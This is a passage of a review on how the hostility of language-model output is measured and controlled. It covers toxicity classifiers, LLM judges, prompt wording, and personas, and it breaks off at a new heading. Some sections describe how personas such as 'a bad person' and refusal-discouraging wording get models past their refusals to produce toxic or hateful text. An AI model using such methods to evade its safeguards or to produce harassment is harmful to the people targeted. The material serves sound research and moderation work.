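# Controlling toxicity and hostility in text generated by language models: methods, realism and misuse

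## What toxicity and hostility mean and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of human writing, including insults and contempt. People can make its output more or less hostile by describing the tone they want, giving the model a character to play or example posts to copy, or altering the numbers inside the model while it writes. Social scientists use these methods to generate arguments in artificial online communities, developers of moderation software use them to make training material, and some people use them to harass others.

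Suppose someone asks a model for a mildly hostile comment about a new cycle lane and then for a very hostile one. The mild comment might read, "Whoever planned this has never tried to park here." The harsh one might read, "You people are idiots and you have ruined this street." The harsh comment is clearly more hostile, but in more than one way, since it adds an insult and shifts the target from an absent planner to the reader. Judging how much more hostile it is, or whether another model would have gone as far given the same request, requires a numerical score. The *requested level* is the degree of hostility asked for, and the *measured level* is the degree that raters or software find in the result. Any claim about control depends on comparing the two, so it can be only as reliable as the measurement.

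### The models

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt before the user's text to set the model's role and rules. The first stage of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening of an angry forum thread, it will write more angry posts. Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which carries out requests and usually refuses some of them. Refusal complicates measurement because a model that declines to write a very hostile comment, or writes a softer one, creates a gap between the requested and measured levels of hostility that doesn't reflect its ability to write.

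Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and can alter them so that they stop refusing requests.

### Toxicity, incivility, hostility and hate speech

Most studies take their definition of toxicity from Perspective, a free comment-scoring service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack.

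The part of the definition about people leaving has not held up well, because some readers stay to argue. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service, cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. It also cites evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger reply trees than civil ones. Jigsaw's instructions to raters were also looser than its public definition, since raters could label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or its likely effect alone.

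Hostility is the expression of anger, contempt or aggression towards a person or group, with or without rude words. Political scientists more often study incivility, a needlessly disrespectful tone towards the people in a discussion or its topic. Both overlap with toxicity but differ from it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets from members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

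The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks people, or speaks of them in pejorative or discriminatory terms, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. This is a working definition, not a legal one, and it covers more than the incitement that international human rights law prohibits. It excludes remarks about states, public officials and the tenets of a religion. Calling a minister a clown is therefore toxic and hostile but not hate speech, unless it attacks the minister because of their identity.

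Individual words are a poor guide to whether a text is toxic or hostile. "You magnificent bastard, you actually did it!" is profane but, between friends, affectionate. "Members of that faith are pleasant enough, but one would not want them teaching children" is hateful, though it contains no rude word. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them benign and half toxic. Although 98.2% of the statements contained no slur or profanity, human annotators who checked a difficult part of the collection judged 94.5% of the toxic examples in that part to be hate speech.

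### The classifiers

Perspective is a classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a toxicity score, here from 0 to 1. It learned from comments labelled by crowds of paid raters. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues attribute much of its success in research to its being free, fast and already widely used in other papers. It receives each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about the speaker or target, so a joke between friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. It also reads only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. Its scores are not comparable across languages, as one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

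Harmless sentences that mention identity terms can also receive high toxicity scores. In an example from a slide deck that Jigsaw presented in 2019, a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82. The identity words had appeared mostly in abusive text in the model's training data, so it learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

The company Unitary trained Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. Up to ten raters marked each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. In the model card *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Hanu warns that comments with swearing are likely to be labelled toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even when the author is mocking themselves. Because Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, its agreement with Perspective is weak evidence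 that either is right.

ToxiGen offers a different kind of scoring tool. Hartvigsen and colleagues further trained existing classifiers on statements generated by GPT-3. One of these classifiers was based on RoBERTa, a small language model that developers use to sort text rather than write it. The training improved the classifiers' performance by 7 to 19% on three collections of implicit hate written by people. A high score from such a classifier points towards disparagement of a minority group, and is much less relevant to other hostility, such as an argument between neighbours. The classifiers also have a limitation for studies of control. Most of ToxiGen's labels record what kind of statement the researchers prompted GPT-3 to write, so the classifiers in effect learned to recognise the requested level of toxicity.

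Hostility has its own measure, which dispenses with labelled examples of the comments. Rasmussen, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *'Super-Unsupervised' Classification for Labelling Text*, developed the approach, and Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, applied it to millions of Reddit comments. An algorithm first gives every word a vector, a list of numbers, such that words which turn up in similar company get similar vectors. The researchers average the vectors of all the words in a comment and take the cosine of the angle between that average and the vector for "hate":

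hostility = cos(average of the comment's word vectors, vector for "hate")

The comment scores higher the closer its vocabulary is to "hate" and its neighbours, such as "hostile", "racist" and "intolerance". The method classified hostile comments with 74% accuracy against expert ratings. Some of its errors probably arise because averaging discards word order, and a comment that condemns racism uses much the same words as one that expresses it. Such errors may cancel out in an average over millions of comments, which is how Wang and colleagues used the measure. They matter much more when the measure is used to judge whether a single generated comment is as hostile as the user wanted.

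Scores from different instruments are not on the same scale. On the same Reddit comments, Wang and colleagues found an average hostility of 0.504 and an average Detoxify toxicity of 0.173. The hostility score is a cosine, not a share or a probability, so these averages do not mean that the comments were three times as hostile as they were toxic.

### Probability, severity and thresholds

In Detoxify's training data, as Wang and colleagues explain, a comment's label is the fraction of raters who thought it was toxic, and the model learns to predict that fraction. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the model predicts about 90% of raters would call the comment toxic, and it doesn't measure how severe the comment is. "You are an idiot" is a mild insult, but it should score high because nearly everyone recognises it as rude. A quiet remark about knowing where someone's children go to school might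 split the raters and score far lower, though most people would find it much worse to receive.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that raters' judgements of toxicity also vary with their experience of harassment, whether they belong to a group that harassers often target, and their attitude to filtering online discussion. Even raters who agreed that a comment was toxic disagreed over whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

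Perspective's scores are harder still to interpret. Jigsaw normalised them on a set in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that they match neither severity nor the actual rate of agreement among raters. This is a problem for research on controlled hostility, because once a comment is so rude that everybody calls it toxic, its score can barely rise. A user could ask for and get a much worse comment while the score rose only from 0.95 to 0.97.

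Researchers often choose a threshold and report the percentage of texts that score above it as toxic. The choice of threshold can decide the result. Suppose a model writes ten comments when asked for mild hostility and ten more when asked for strong hostility. The first ten score 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.90. The second ten score 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.62, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.94.

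| Threshold | Toxic share, mild request | Toxic share, strong request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |

Asking for more hostility seems to have reduced toxicity with a threshold of 0.5 but doubled it with a threshold of 0.6. The comments are the same in both rows, and the average scores, 0.44 and 0.47, barely differ.

Real thresholds vary at least this much. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, set a default of 0.8 for moderators. Many research papers use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that they often don't report it. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, began with 1,854,320 comments from around the second US presidential debate of 2024 and kept the tenth with the highest Perspective toxicity scores, which put their threshold at 0.578. They then dropped everyone with fewer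 than three such comments, which left 62,598 comments, about 3.4% of the original. This kind of threshold suits their purpose, which was to find out whom persistent attackers attack. It could not show whether one set of comments is more toxic than another if the researcher recalculated it for each set, because a tenth of any set would pass.

### Language models as judges

The newer way to measure hostility is to use another language model as a judge. A researcher gives it a text, a definition and a scale, and it returns a rating. The researcher can ask for severity directly, which avoids the difficulty with probabilities.

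Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025) gave that reason in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* for not using Perspective in a study of millions of posts about US immigration. They first tried two small models on English texts that people had already rated from 1 (benign) to 5 (highly toxic). The correlation with the human ratings was 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell in perfect step. They used Gemma because it cost about $20 for the whole job, and the OpenAI model would have cost nearly ten times as much. A correlation of 0.77 is respectable for a matter on which people differ, but correlation doesn't detect a constant error. A model that rated every text a full point too high would have the same correlation, yet the extra point would distort a comparison of requested and measured toxicity levels.

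In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured that error. They had a model write sentences of varying toxicity, and fifteen people rated each one from 1 to 7. Agreement among the raters was 0.68, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 among other raters who judged whether sentences were positive or negative in sentiment. The researchers then tested ten recent models as judges on 521 of the sentences, each with three prompts and four rating scales. On average, a judge's ratings were 0.16 points from the human mean, while Detoxify's were 1.03 points below it and Perspective's were 0.82 below.

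The judges' advantage over the classifiers is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the classifiers' probabilities linearly to the 1-to-7 scale, so that 0.5 became a 4, but the probability that a text is toxic doesn't measure how severe the toxicity is. On single sentences, 83% of the judge designs had an average error of more than half a point, counting errors in either direction. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Longer instructions with examples reduced the typical bias from 0.21 to 0.12.

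A small average error can hide a damaging one if the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, October 2026) reported this pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which labelled 1.25 million news comments that crowd raters had already judged. Among the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a similar form of address, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

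This matters because people address each other more as a thread goes on. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies deep. As a result, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, which makes discussions appear to escalate, but falls by 0.12 points under the crowd's labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to should have helped, but it made the false rise worse.

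All seven language models that Yue tested flagged direct address too readily, and the usual check, agreement with human ratings, would not have exposed the problem. When Haiku gave ratings from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 27B did, yet Haiku's ratings produced the false escalation and Gemma's did not. The harsh comment about the cycle lane began with "You people". If models generally use direct address when a user asks for more hostility, a judge with this bias will find a steeper rise from mild to severe than human readers would. Nobody appears to have tested this on text that models wrote on request, and Yue did not find the bias in dialogues between people and chatbots, so the size of the effect on such text is unknown. Yue proposes having people label a well-chosen sample and using their labels to correct the model's. A thousand human labels were enough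 to rule out Haiku's escalation.

### The closing of Perspective

Researchers are moving to model judges partly because Perspective is shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

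Comparisons between studies were already less reliable than they looked, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe another team's rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings used to test whether models continue them with toxic text. Under the later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number counted as toxic. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity ranking. Two papers that used the same service and threshold a year apart could therefore disagree only because the classifier had changed.

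Nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. A researcher with a new classifier can run it on those texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. This gives a rough conversion between the two for the kinds of text in the archive, mostly human comments, and a much less certain one for the output of a model released in 2027.

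Other tools can replace Perspective. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) released an open classifier that beats it on a test set of news comments, but the labels in that set derive from Jigsaw's own rating scheme, so the result shows a better fit to that scheme rather than a better concept of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the company can change the model without changing the service's name, which is how the trouble with Perspective arose. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight classifiers with fixed versions, human labels where possible and, for model judges, publication of the exact prompt and settings. Researchers can then rescore an older study's generated texts alongside those of a new one, provided the older study published the texts and not just its Perspective percentages.

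## Asking for a level of hostility in the prompt

The simplest way to control a model's hostility is to state the level in the prompt. A user can give a number ("hostility 3 out of 5"), an adverb ("slightly hostile", "very hostile") or a description of what a comment at that level does, such as "sharply criticises the planners of a cycle lane but insults nobody". None of this requires access to the model's parameters, so anyone with a chatbot can try it.

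Numbers, adverbs and descriptions leave different amounts for the model to interpret. A number means little until the user explains what 0 and 5 look like. An adverb has only its loose everyday meaning, so "very angry" can describe both a stiff letter and a screaming fit. A description specifies the content more precisely, but the user has to write one for every level and can't be sure that the levels are evenly spaced. Some studies attach the request to a character instead. For example, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) includes a propensity for toxicity in the descriptions of its simulated forum users.

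### What good control requires

Suppose a researcher wants a hundred comments about a cycle lane at each of five levels of hostility. The measured hostility should rise with each requested level and cover the full range. Comments at the same level should be about equally hostile. They should also stay on topic, because a model can produce hostile comments that just swear and ignore the cycle lane, and these are no use to someone studying arguments about transport.

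Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, turned these requirements into measurements. They define control as

R = M(Q, A, cv), such that intensity(R, A) ∝ cv

Here Q is a query, A is an attribute such as anger, cv is the control value (the requested level, a whole number from 0 to 9) and R is the response that the model M writes. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each one-point increase in cv should add the same amount of anger, which is a stricter requirement than higher values producing angrier responses.

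It also requires a scale on which equal steps mean something, and Zhou and colleagues built one from comparisons. They showed GPT-4 two responses at a time, asked which was angrier, and converted the answers into ratings with the Elo system, best known for ranking chess players. A text gains points when the judge picks it and loses them when the judge picks its rival, and it gains more for beating a text with a higher rating. The gap between two ratings then gives the chance that the judge would call text A the angrier one:

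P(A angrier than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher, the chance is 64%. To save money, the researchers first rated a library of 300 texts thoroughly, then compared each new text only with library texts of similar rating. This took as few as a third of the comparisons. When people judged a sample of the pairs, their choices closely matched the predicted percentages.

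Pairwise comparisons work well for measuring hostility because a judge can still pick the worse of two very abusive comments when both have toxicity scores near the maximum. However, Elo ratings are relative. A rating of 1,900 has meaning only within the set of texts that produced it, so two studies can compare their results only if they use the same library of texts.

From the ratings, Zhou and colleagues calculate a calibration error, which they call Mean-MAE. For each control value c they average the ratings of the responses, r(c), and compare the average with a target, r*(c), on a straight line between the lowest and highest ratings they want to cover. With n levels:

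r*(c) = R_min + (c / (n − 1)) × (R_max − R_min)

Mean-MAE = (1/n) × the sum over all c of |r(c) − r*(c)|

(The paper's formula omits the division by n, although its text describes an average.) Because this measure averages the ratings at each level first, a model that answered a request for moderate anger with one serene reply and one enraged reply could have zero error. A second measure, Mean-STD, detects this spread by taking the standard deviation of the ratings at each level and averaging it across the levels. The third, relevance, is the share of responses that GPT-4 Turbo judged relevant to the query.

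In a small example with five levels, suppose that the measured means are already on the same scale as the request:

| Requested level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mean | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The average error is 0.52, about half a step, and the measured levels rise in the requested order, with a correlation of 0.92 between requested and measured levels. But the top three levels lie within 0.3 of each other, so a reader could hardly tell them apart, while going from level 1 to level 2 adds 1.9. The user can mostly turn hostility on or off, with little control over its degree. Average error and correlation don't show this, so a study of control should publish the measured mean at every level.

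Asking for a level of hostility should also leave the text's other traits unchanged. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, "slightly" more formal or "much" harder to read. They scored each text on formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length, and treated the four scores as coordinates. This let them split a model's error into miscalibration, which is the error along the requested direction, and side effects, which are the error at right angles to it.

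The same arithmetic works for hostility. Suppose a user asks a model to raise a comment's hostility by 0.4 and leave its length alone, and the model raises hostility by 0.3 but cuts the length by 0.4. The miscalibration is the missing 0.1 divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.25. The text has moved a total of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. On the four traits that Chang and colleagues tested, the best median side-effect score was 0.72, from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording the prompt was ineffective, even when it told the model to change nothing else. They did not test hostility, but its likely side effects include more swearing and more direct address, either of which can raise a classifier's or a judge's score on its own.

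### Results for anger

Of the five attributes that Zhou and colleagues tested, anger is the closest to hostility. The models had to answer questions, such as why they kept interrupting someone, in three sentences and a given tone. The researchers collected 20 phrases for the tone, from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid, maximum anger". For each model, they kept the ten phrases that best combined low error, low variation and high relevance on a separate set of questions. They then repeated the test with ten phrases chosen for their performance on the other models. For two models, they also tried a fixed list of adverbs, from "extremely not" angry to "extremely" angry.

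| Model | Phrases tuned to the model | Phrases chosen on other models | Fixed adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.86 | – |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.63 | 1.08 | – |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.72 | 0.84 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.50 | 1.49 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 1.94 | – |

These are Mean-MAE figures for anger, and lower is better. Zhou and colleagues don't state the unit, but the figures make sense as steps on the 0-to-9 scale, each about 140 Elo points wide. They can't be Elo points themselves, because the anger scale covers well over a thousand. If the unit is steps, GPT-4 with tuned phrases missed the target by half a step on average, and Llama-2 70B with plain adverbs missed it by two.

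Half a step is a good average, but individual texts were much less predictable. GPT-4's ratings at a single level had a standard deviation of 1.03 steps. If the ratings followed a bell curve and the levels were exactly one step apart, a text written for one level would come out angrier than a text written for the next level up about a quarter of the time. This matters a good deal to someone who shows participants in an experiment one comment at each level, but hardly at all to someone who only needs the average of a thousand comments to rise with the requested level.

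Error did not consistently fall as the Llama-2 models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the paper's text describes a steady decline. For anger, it rose from 0.63 to 0.72 and then 1.50. Among the other attributes, the largest model had a lower error than the smallest for conciseness and ease of understanding, but a higher one for happiness and formality.

Two features of the test probably make the models look better than they are. GPT-4 judged the anger as well as writing some of it, which gave it an advantage if it expresses anger the same way it recognises it. The scale is also mild. Its bottom step is serenity, and a typical short sentence at the top is "I won't tolerate this madness!" Control over that range is weak evidence of control over the range from rudeness to serious abuse, where moderators do most of their work.

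All these models date from 2022 or 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. The figures are out of date, but the method would work just as well today.

### Why wording does not transfer between models

For five of the six models, phrases chosen on other models gave a larger error than phrases tuned for the model itself, and for Mistral 7B the error more than doubled. The exception was Llama-2 70B, whose error was 1.49 with phrases from other models and 1.50 with tuned ones. Tuning still reduced its variation within a level from 1.67 steps to 0.87 and raised its relevance from 0.72 to 0.83. The researchers had selected phrases on all three measures together, so a model could improve overall without its average error falling.

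The same level can require very different phrases in different models. The best phrase for reaching level 3 out of 9 on formality was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama-2 70B. The order of the phrases also differed between models. Some of this is probably noise, since picking ten phrases out of 20 on a limited set of questions will favour a few that did well by chance. But real differences are also likely, because the effect of a phrase such as "quite angry" depends on how those words were used in the model's training text and on the later training that made the model polite. Both vary between developers, so the same phrase produces a different level in each model.

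A prompt that a study calibrated on one model is therefore only a starting point for a different model, including an updated version released under the same name.

Numbers may specify a level of hostility more consistently than words, since 3 out of 4 is the same fraction everywhere. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this, from an experiment in which models had to think about a concept while writing. Asking them to think "intensely" did not reliably control the concept's internal strength, but asking for intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 put that strength in the right order in most of the models. The researchers measured activity inside the models, though, not the text they wrote. For emotional writing, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, instead translated every number into words, arguing that models can't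 turn arbitrary values into moods. It is still unclear whether numbers or words work better for hostility.

### Output milder than the request

Models make systematic errors when asked for a particular mood. Fazzi and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models a character to play and a mood described on two five-step scales, one for how pleasant the feeling was (valence) and one for how activated the person was (arousal). A separate classifier then rated the replies. The models tended to write text that was more pleasant and less activated than requested. Because anger is unpleasant and highly activated, both errors make an angry character's text milder.

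Some models barely responded to the request. The rank correlation between requested and measured valence was 0.78 for Mistral 7B, but only 0.15 for Orca 2. Arousal was harder to control, and the correlation was just 0.17 even for Mistral 7B. In 20-round conversations generated by the four best models, text from characters in a negative mood was often more than two steps too pleasant on the five-step scale. In one exchange, a character whom the prompt described as feeling very negative and very excited soon told the other, "You're impossible, Marie. I love that about you."

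Part of the explanation is that models have a pleasant default tone, which a request for hostility has to overcome. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models rarely replied with anger or disgust, even to users who expressed those emotions. A one-line instruction could still change their emotional style a great deal.

Kim and Khalid (2026) measured this shortfall in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a requested valence and arousal, each between −1 and 1, then varied the request while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They calculated the gain, which is the slope of the measured level against the requested level. The gain is 1 if the output changes as much as the request and 0 if it doesn't change. (In the five-level example above, the gain is 0.73.) The model's gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for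 arousal. When the researchers requested a valence of 1, the most pleasant tone possible, the output's measured valence was about 0.19.

On the same test, the correlation for valence was 0.94. The model put the levels in almost perfect order but kept them within a narrow band around neutral. Reporting only the correlation would have made the control look excellent.

Kim and Khalid trace the compression to the training method, which generates several candidate replies to each request, scores them, and trains the model to prefer the one closest to the target. Even the most extreme candidate in each batch had an average valence of only 0.22, positive or negative, so training had no strong example to reward. Replacing the written request with a learned numerical signal didn't help. Training on more extreme targets and a larger, more varied batch of candidates raised the gain for valence to 0.40,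 which is still far from 1. The average gain for arousal hardly changed.

The actual compression may be smaller than these figures suggest. The program that measured emotion was trained on mostly neutral text, which could pull its scores towards the middle, and Kim and Khalid had no human readers to check it against. It was also noticeably less accurate for arousal than for valence. But Fazzi and colleagues found the same tendency using a different measuring tool and different models. Neither team tested toxicity, where if anything I would expect more compression, because developers specifically train models to avoid it.

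### Refusals and the top of the scale

A model that refuses hostile requests can't cover the whole scale. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study that had asked models for hostile and non-hostile statements about 34 identity groups. Becker and colleagues sent each of nine models 1,836 requests, many of them worded to discourage refusal. The earlier study had obtained 312 hateful texts from GPT-4, but the new one obtained none from GPT-4 Turbo or from two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. Those two newer models each declined more than 1,500 of the requests. An older open-weight model from the French company Mistral produced hate speech in about two-thirds of its responses. "Very hostile" therefore can't mean the same thing across these models, because some refuse at much lower levels of hostility than others.

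Whether a model refuses depends on the target as well as the intensity of the hostility. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* that the GPT-4 of early 2023 would write insults on request, with an average Perspective score of 0.478 and a maximum of 0.892, but refused when the request named an identity group. With such a model, a researcher could get the full range of hostility towards the planners of a cycle lane but only the bottom of the range towards a religious minority. A comparison of the two sets of comments would then reflect the refusal policy more than anything about the targets.

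Refusals can also make the mean score misleading. Suppose a researcher asks ten times for level 4 and gets six refusals and four comments that measure 3.5. Counting the refusals as zero gives a mean of 1.4, which makes it look as if the model writes mild comments when asked for harsh ones. Dropping them gives 3.5, which makes control look nearly perfect. The results therefore need a separate column for the refusal rate, beside the mean for the comments the model wrote.

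Softening is harder to spot than refusal because the softened text may still sound aggressive. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), leading models played 800 fictional characters, and other models scored how faithful each performance was. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came before the villains, between flawed but decent characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). The models had most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often substituted superficial aggression. A request for more hostility may likewise produce more shouting where a person would have expressed contempt, and a classifier that responds mainly to rude words would count that as success.

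### Graded toxicity in current models

Few studies test graded toxicity directly, and no published study appears to prompt current models for several levels of toxicity or hostility and compare each requested level with human ratings of the output. The best substitute is the evidence on anger, mood and formality, which comes mostly from small or older models.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff came close to measuring how well a model produces a requested level of toxicity, though they did not set out to do so. For their test of model judges, they asked Grok 4.1, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2025, for sentences at five levels of toxicity. They did not show the highest level to the human raters because some of the sentences might have harmed them.

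Their ratings suggest that such a test would run into trouble at the top of the scale. No sentence got a 7 from all fifteen raters, but some averaged 6.7 or more even without Grok's top level, so a seven-point scale would have left almost no room to rate anything worse. Pairwise comparisons would avoid that problem, though people would still have to read the sentences. A model judge could spare them most of the reading, but its ratings would be least certain at the top of the scale, where there would be few human ratings to check them against.

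Until someone runs such a test, a researcher who needs graded hostility has to calibrate the chosen model first. The researcher can request every level on a trial set of topics, measure the results, and choose the wording whose mean score is closest to each target. Generating many candidates and keeping the closest also works, as Chang and colleagues found for their four traits, but it requires generating much more text. Some levels will still be unreachable. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calibrates changes to a model's internal state instead of its prompt, marks such levels before testing begins. The same rule would improve studies that rely on prompts. In the five-level example, it would be better to report two levels of hostility, mild and strong, than to label the comments from 0 to 4.

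## Personas, roles and example posts as indirect controls

A prompt can change how hostile a model's text is without mentioning hostility. A user can ask for a comment by a shopkeeper who blames the new cycle lane for his lost customers, tell the model to act as a troll, or paste in thirty of someone's old posts and ask for the next one. The model then has to infer the tone, whereas a request for a comment at hostility level 4 specifies it. This suits researchers who want simulated people to argue as real people would but don't know in advance how rude each one should be.

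Personas and example posts likely affect toxicity through three mechanisms. A persona may lead the model to imitate text that its training data associates with that sort of person, in which case toxicity should vary with the persona's reputation. Example posts may set a pattern for the model to continue, much as a base model continues an angry thread, and toxicity should then vary with that of the examples. Either may also weaken the restraint that the model learned in later training, so that it refuses less often and writes things in character that it would otherwise refuse.

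### Assigned personas

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of personas in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*. In March 2023 they used the system prompt to give 90 personas to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. Most were historical figures, and the rest were common names or bare descriptions such as "a good person". The model then made remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and completed 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the toxicity of more than half a million resulting texts.

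| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Chance of answering a request for toxic text | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

The model almost stopped refusing when given the persona "a bad person", which is direct evidence that the persona weakened its restraint. With the persona "a normal person", it also answered nearly three times as often as with no persona, although its remarks were hardly more toxic.

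Deshpande and colleagues tested the imitation explanation too. They asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and the estimated badness correlated at 0.7 with the toxicity of the persona's remarks. Average toxicity was 0.40 for dictators and 0.15 for businesspeople. This fits imitation but doesn't rule out weakened restraint, because when playing dictators the model also answered 86% of the requests for toxic text, compared with 52% when playing businesspeople. Toxicity scores were lower and closer together when the model completed sentences instead of giving opinions, at 0.16 for dictators and 0.11 for businesspeople.

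These scores overstate what a persona does in ordinary use. Most of the prompts asked for something negative, and the researchers kept only the highest score from five attempts at each remark. If five attempts scored 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60, the result would be 0.60, although their mean is 0.19. Averaged over all the personas, toxicity was 0.28 when the prompt asked for something bad about a subject and 0.17 when it just asked for a remark.

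GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later models respond to personas too. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, translated many of the same personas into Chinese and tried them on four models, collecting about 369,000 texts from each. For the personas that were bare descriptions, such as "a nasty person", they calculated a ratio:

r = toxicity with the persona / toxicity with no persona

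A ratio of 1 means the persona made no difference. For the most hostile personas, the median ratio reached about 9.4 in Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo and more than 10 in DeepSeek-V3, but was usually only 1 to 1.3 in Tencent's Hunyuan. In Baidu's Ernie 4.5, it passed 40 for one persona, even when the prompt asked for something good. Ernie's default toxicity was close to zero, so this ratio doesn't mean its output was four times as toxic as DeepSeek's. For example, a fortyfold rise from 0.01 and a tenfold rise from 0.04 both end at 0.4.

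Liu and colleagues attribute Hunyuan's small ratios to its strong safeguards. On a subset of the requests, Hunyuan initially refused close to half, whereas DeepSeek refused about 7%. Refusals can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen refused about 30% and still had large ratios. The ratios also describe only the answers the models gave, so the answers Hunyuan did give must have stayed mild.

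Some of a model's restraint seems to persist when it plays a character and to shape the kind of hostility it produces. In the role-playing test by Yi and colleagues, models often replaced villains' deceit with crude aggression. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, for example, turned a meeting between two scheming rulers into a shouting match with insults and threats. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote the same scene as a contest of hints and provocations. It was the best of the tested models at playing villains, although it was only tenth in a general ranking of chatbots.

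### Political identity and past posts

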